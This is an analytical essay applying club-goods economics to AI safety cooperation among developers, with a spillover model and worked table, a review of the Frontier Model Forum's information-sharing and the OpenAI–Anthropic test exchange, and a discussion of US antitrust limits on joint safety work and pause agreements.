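A developer that leaves an open coalition still gets the full benefit of any safety work the remaining members do. If members could keep part of that benefit to themselves, leaving would be less attractive and the coalition could be larger. But they would then be withholding safety work that other developers could use at almost no extra cost. Competition law also limits what rival companies may agree on.

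### Buchanan's clubs

The economist James Buchanan developed the theory of club goods in 1965, with a shared swimming pool as one of his examples. Each new member reduces what the others pay for the pool but makes it more crowded. The club should stop admitting people when the extra crowding harms the members as much as the savings help them. It also needs a fence, because nobody would pay to join if anyone could swim for free.

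The risk of a leak grows with a safety club's membership. If crowding were the only concern, the best club would admit every developer, because one developer's use of safety knowledge doesn't leave less for the others. But suppose members exchange methods of getting past their models' safeguards, and each member independently has a 2% chance per year of letting those methods reach criminals. The chance of a leak in a given year is then about 11% with six members and 45% with 30.

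An AI safety club can seldom exclude outsiders from all the benefits of its work. Members can refuse to share a list of attacks with other developers, but if the list makes members' models safer, those developers still benefit from fewer scandals that turn the public against the whole industry. The spillover rate, θ, is the share of the benefit that reaches outsiders. It is 1 for a public good and 0 for a pure club good.

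### How much a club has to withhold

In the original five-developer game, a developer that leaves the full coalition gets a payoff of 19.8 instead of 15, because it still benefits from all 3.2 units that the other four provide. If it can use only 75% of their work, it has 2.4 units from them and 0.2 of its own, and its payoff is 6 × 2.6 − 0.6 = 15. It then gains nothing by leaving, so the full coalition is just stable.

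The general formula below extends that game and does not come from a published paper. Members receive all of one another's work, while outsiders receive a share θ of it. Everyone receives all of the outsiders' work, and banks have no safeguards of their own. As before, a unit of safety is worth b to a developer that receives it, and effort s costs cs²/2. Each member of a coalition of p developers invests pb/c, and each outsider invests b/c.

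A member receives the work of all p members, which is worth p²b²/c to it. If it leaves, the p − 1 remaining members each invest (p − 1)b/c. The leaver gets a share θ of that and all of its own smaller effort, worth [1 + θ(p − 1)²]b²/c in total. It saves (p² − 1)b²/2c in effort. Subtracting the saving from the lost benefit gives

gain from staying = (b²/c) × [(p² − 1)/2 − θ(p − 1)²]

which is the same as

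gain from staying = (b²/c) × (p − 1)/2 × [(1 + 2θ) − (2θ − 1)p]

If θ is 0.5 or less, the last bracket is positive for any p, so everyone joins. If θ is above 0.5, the largest stable coalition is the whole number at or below

(1 + 2θ) / (2θ − 1)

or the number of developers, if that is smaller. This gives the familiar three members at θ = 1, four at 0.8 and five at 0.75. The table applies the formula to ten developers, with b = 6 and c = 30 as in the original game.

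| Spillover rate, θ | Members | Total safety effort | Each member receives | Each outsider receives | All ten receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3.2 | 13.8 | 18.6 | 171.6 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 3.2 | 13.8 | 17.5 | 164.0 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 4.4 | 16.8 | 22.0 | 199.0 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 6.0 | 21.0 | 27.9 | 244.5 |
| 0.7 | 6 | 8.0 | 26.4 | 34.4 | 296.2 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 20.0 | 60.0 | – | 600.0 |

If the club withholds a tenth of the benefit from outsiders, nobody else joins, the members receive what they did before, and each outsider loses about 1.1. The club has to withhold at least a sixth before a fourth developer finds it worth joining. At θ = 0.8, even the outsiders are better off than under full sharing, because 80% of what four members produce is more than all of what three produce.

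Keeping all ten developers in the club requires withholding about 39% from anyone who leaves. With 50 developers, it would take about 48%. Once everyone has joined, there is nobody to exclude, so the club doesn't have to carry out the threat as long as developers believe it. A club that can withhold a quarter could keep every developer in an industry of five, but would get only five members in an industry of 50.

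### Objections to withholding safety

Exclusion wastes safety that the members could share without giving anything up. At θ = 0.7, each of the four outsiders misses 2.16 units, worth about 13 to it. Within the model, outsiders are still better off with exclusion, because if the six members shared everything, three of them would leave and outsiders would receive 18.6 instead of 34.4. This justification fails if the club would have had six members anyway, since exclusion would then withhold safety without bringing anyone in.

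Without a club, companies would sometimes keep safety research secret rather than publish it. *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, an online comment about that industry body, suggests that companies might let rivals see safety research that their lawyers and press offices would never let them publish. In that case, a club increases the number of developers that can use the research. Publication can also be dangerous, since a list of working attacks is as useful to criminals as to developers.

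Withholding is also less attractive when accidents at an outsider hurt the members. At θ = 0.8, the six outsiders together miss 3.84 units of safety, and each of the three original members gains 3 because withholding attracted a fourth. That gain disappears if each missed unit leads to accidents that do about 0.8 of damage to each member, only about an eighth of what the unit is worth to the outsider. Above that level, members would do better to share everything, and an outsider that knew this would not take the threat of exclusion seriously.

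A club can partly avoid this by choosing what to withhold. It could warn everyone about a fault that lets models escape from tests, while giving only members a tool that makes testing cheaper. Or it could offer the tool to any developer that meets stated conditions, such as containing its experimental models properly and reporting accidents. Only developers that refused the conditions would then go without it. The club would have to inspect applicants, and still decide what to do about careless developers that refuse.

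In 2015, the economist William Nordhaus proposed a climate club whose members adopt a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on imports from non-members. Non-members lose some trade but still enjoy the better climate, so none of the climate benefit is wasted. In his simulations, small tariffs sustained large clubs when the carbon price was moderate, but this became harder as the price rose.

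In the game with ten developers and full sharing, a developer gains 37.8 by leaving the full coalition. Any larger penalty would keep it in, without the coalition having to withhold any safety. Some AI companies sell the cloud computing on which smaller developers depend, and they could cut it off as a penalty. But while governments can impose tariffs by law, a group of companies that cut off a rival's computing power would probably have to defend itself in court.

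That power to harm rivals is the third reason to distrust safety clubs. In September 2026, after Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked permission to discuss a slowdown with competitors, Aidan Gomez of the Canadian developer Cohere objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies". The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* also quotes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), who said companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption were asking for barriers to entry. China Daily called the proposed pacing agreement a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

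A standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning has raised the same worry. OpenAI confirmed the plan on 15 September, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* says it is modelled on the self-regulator that oversees American brokers. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports, citing unnamed sources, that the three companies hope to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight.

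According to 李's Chinese summary of that report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the body would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting accidents, and accredit auditors. Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round of assessments. Some people in the industry fear that the body will become a barrier to entry and that these developers will have little say in its standards.

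In the spillover model, every member of the club in the table gains when another developer joins and does its share. This suggests that a safety club has no reason to turn away a developer that accepts its conditions, unless it fears a leak. A club that rejects such a developer without that fear, or sets conditions that only a very large company can afford, is probably protecting its members' sales.

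### What existing arrangements keep from outsiders

Developers already share some safety work selectively, but none of the arrangements in the table is a full coalition, because none commits its members to choose their safety investments together.

| Arrangement | What the companies can withhold | From whom | What outsiders still receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Details of attacks, threats and dangerous capabilities | Developers outside the Forum, deployers and the public | Safer models from members, and whatever the Forum publishes |
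| OpenAI and Anthropic's exchange of tests | The tests themselves and the staff time to run them | Every other developer | The published findings, and any improvements to the two companies' models |
| Limits on the strongest cyber features | Use of the features | Anyone the developer has not approved | Repairs to shared software, and fewer attackers with the same tools |

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-supported non-profit. Its director, Meserole (2026), listed its six members in testimony in June: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list leaves out xAI and every Chinese developer. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the members agreed in March 2025 to exchange information about weaknesses in their models, threats such as attempts to steal or manipulate a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale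 harm.

By February 2026, members of the Frontier Model Forum had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) and improved safety procedures. The Forum's *Progress Update* also announced a plan to try sharing with companies outside the Forum, starting with other frontier developers. The Forum intends to share some tools that are too sensitive to publish with a wider group of safety and security specialists. That would raise θ without giving the tools to criminals.

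Many outsiders benefit without seeing any of this information. If Google learns of a jailbreak from Microsoft and trains Gemini to resist it, Starling's customers are safer. But a developer outside the Forum has to discover the same jailbreak itself or wait until someone publishes it. Members therefore benefit from belonging, though nobody has measured by how much.

The agreement gives companies a reason to join but not necessarily to invest more. It is voluntary, and its full text is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether members that read everything but contribute little face any penalty. The shared information is a public good among the members. If the developers in the original game shared all their findings but still chose their investments separately, each would invest 0.2, as before. The club in the spillover model does better because its members also agree to invest more.

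In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic used a more direct exchange, in which each ran its internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models and both published the results. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes this as an example of cooperation that competing developers could extend. Such an exchange makes free-riding difficult because a company that tests nobody's models gets no test in return. A rival also has different tests and a good reason to look hard for faults. But with only two companies, each may test the other leniently in the hope of the same treatment.

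The tests took place after customers were already using the models. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that the companies may have avoided unreleased models for fear of regulators. Access to an unreleased model would show a competitor what the developer was about to sell, and perhaps when. Testing models before release is therefore the most useful form of the exchange, but it also carries the most legal risk.

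Limits on cyber features are meant to exclude attackers, not to reward companies that have contributed to safety. In September 2026, OpenAI placed its GPT-6 Astra model in the highest cyber-risk category of its safety framework. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI said only a small group of testers would have access to the full capabilities.

For approved users, the features are a club good. Suppose 100 banks run the same payment software and five of them have access. If one of the five finds a flaw in that software and the maker repairs it, all 100 banks are safer, but if it finds a flaw in its own code, only that bank benefits. A small lender without access therefore gets help with the shared software but not with its own. But keeping the features from criminals protects everyone for a time, as a delayed release does.

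Defenders want wider access to frontier models. In an open letter in August 2026, more than 100 organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, asked frontier developers for "responsible model access", money, training and practical help. The Korea Times' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats* notes that the letter names no amounts. A developer could grant such access on condition that the recipient reports the flaws it finds, which would make some of the private benefit public. However, access would be a poor reward for joining a safety club, because a company that needs a reward to be careful is a bad choice to receive a dangerous tool.

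### Joint safety work under competition law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output, as illegal per se, meaning that the courts do not consider the reasons for them. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

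Companies can share details of attacks with fairly little antitrust risk. In 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and a 2015 statute exempts it from antitrust law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* calls this a useful model for exchanging model weaknesses and incident reports. Information about release dates, capabilities and training spending is more sensitive because companies compete on them.

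An agreement to pause carries much more legal risk. Felstead analyses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers stop work on similar models whenever one model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and resume only once they have met agreed safety thresholds. The legal risk depends on what each party promises and to whom.

| Form of pause | What a developer promises | Legal risk in the United States |
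|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Nothing. It decides alone, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Agreement between developers | To pause when its own or a rival's model fails | High. A court may treat it as an illegal limit on output |
| Shared auditor | The same, but in a separate contract with the auditor | Lower than for a direct agreement, but one company's failure still stops another's work |
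| Legal requirement | Only to obey the law | None |

Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the features that make a pause effective also help to prove that an agreement exists. In the repeated five-developer game, mutual promises lasted only if developers noticed cheating quickly and responded to it. The inspections, notices and penalties they would use to do this would be evidence against them in court. A vague understanding would be harder to challenge legally but much easier to break.

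Companies also cannot count on safety as a defence. The Supreme Court rejected a safety defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), where engineers had banned competitive bidding on the ground that it would lead to dangerous work. The Court held that the statute does not allow a defence that competition itself is harmful. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic when the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on third parties, but a company that tested this would risk years of litigation and triple damages.

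Some experts are more optimistic. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and that the law already protects them, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*. John Bergmayer, of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, thinks developers have weakened their position by talking about slowing down. He says they could instead have talked about common safety procedures, with later releases as a consequence.

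On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) and Google, alleging an illegal agreement to slow development. The evidence described in the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) is largely public: Amodei's essay of 12 September and supportive replies from the other three companies' leaders the same day. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs accept that AI may be dangerous but say the alleged agreement restricts competition.

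Publicly agreeing with a rival's essay is not obviously a contract or a conspiracy. Courts have refused to treat companies as conspirators merely because they watch each other and act alike. But the suit shows that developers can face costs before they have agreed on any limit, or even said what they would slow down.

Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety discussions. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that companies need not wait for one. Most officials who have spoken publicly also doubt a waiver is necessary. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern, and his department is reportedly considering new guidance. Jonathan Kanter, one of his predecessors, said the law does not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety.

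Competition experts who answered an informal survey for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly opposed a formal exemption too, but many wanted guidance. One reason they gave was that industries have long used safety as a pretext for standards that harm competition.

The Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts judge joint research by the rule of reason and damages are limited to actual losses, but the Act does not cover agreements to restrict output. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* therefore finds that developers who want to slow down together have only partial protection from antitrust liability.

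Companies can also ask the Justice Department to state by letter, in advance, whether it would challenge a plan. The department relaunched this procedure in July 2026, then in August withdrew a letter it had issued in 1987. Lent and Schwartz (2026), in *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*, treat the two events as evidence of both the value and the limits of such letters. Even while a letter remains in force, customers and state governments can still sue.

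The law is thus more favourable to agreements against free-riding than to agreements against racing. Developers that jointly pay for safety research are not limiting what they sell, but those that agree on a common speed or release date may be, even if that would reduce the danger more, as it does in Gan's model. The law also restricts the club's main tool, the threat to withhold its work. In the spillover model, a club with ten possible members must threaten to withhold 39% of its work to keep them all, and Mondaq advises companies to check whether their arrangements exclude rivals unfairly. Membership conditions that any developer can meet would be easier to defend than a closed list of members.

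Competition law can also stop a club from limiting its members' safety efforts. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on technology to reduce emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required. Roger Alford, a former deputy head of the US antitrust division, says AI developers could face a similar accusation if they agreed not to adopt safety measures. A safety club therefore takes much less legal risk by setting a minimum safety standard for its members than by setting a maximum.
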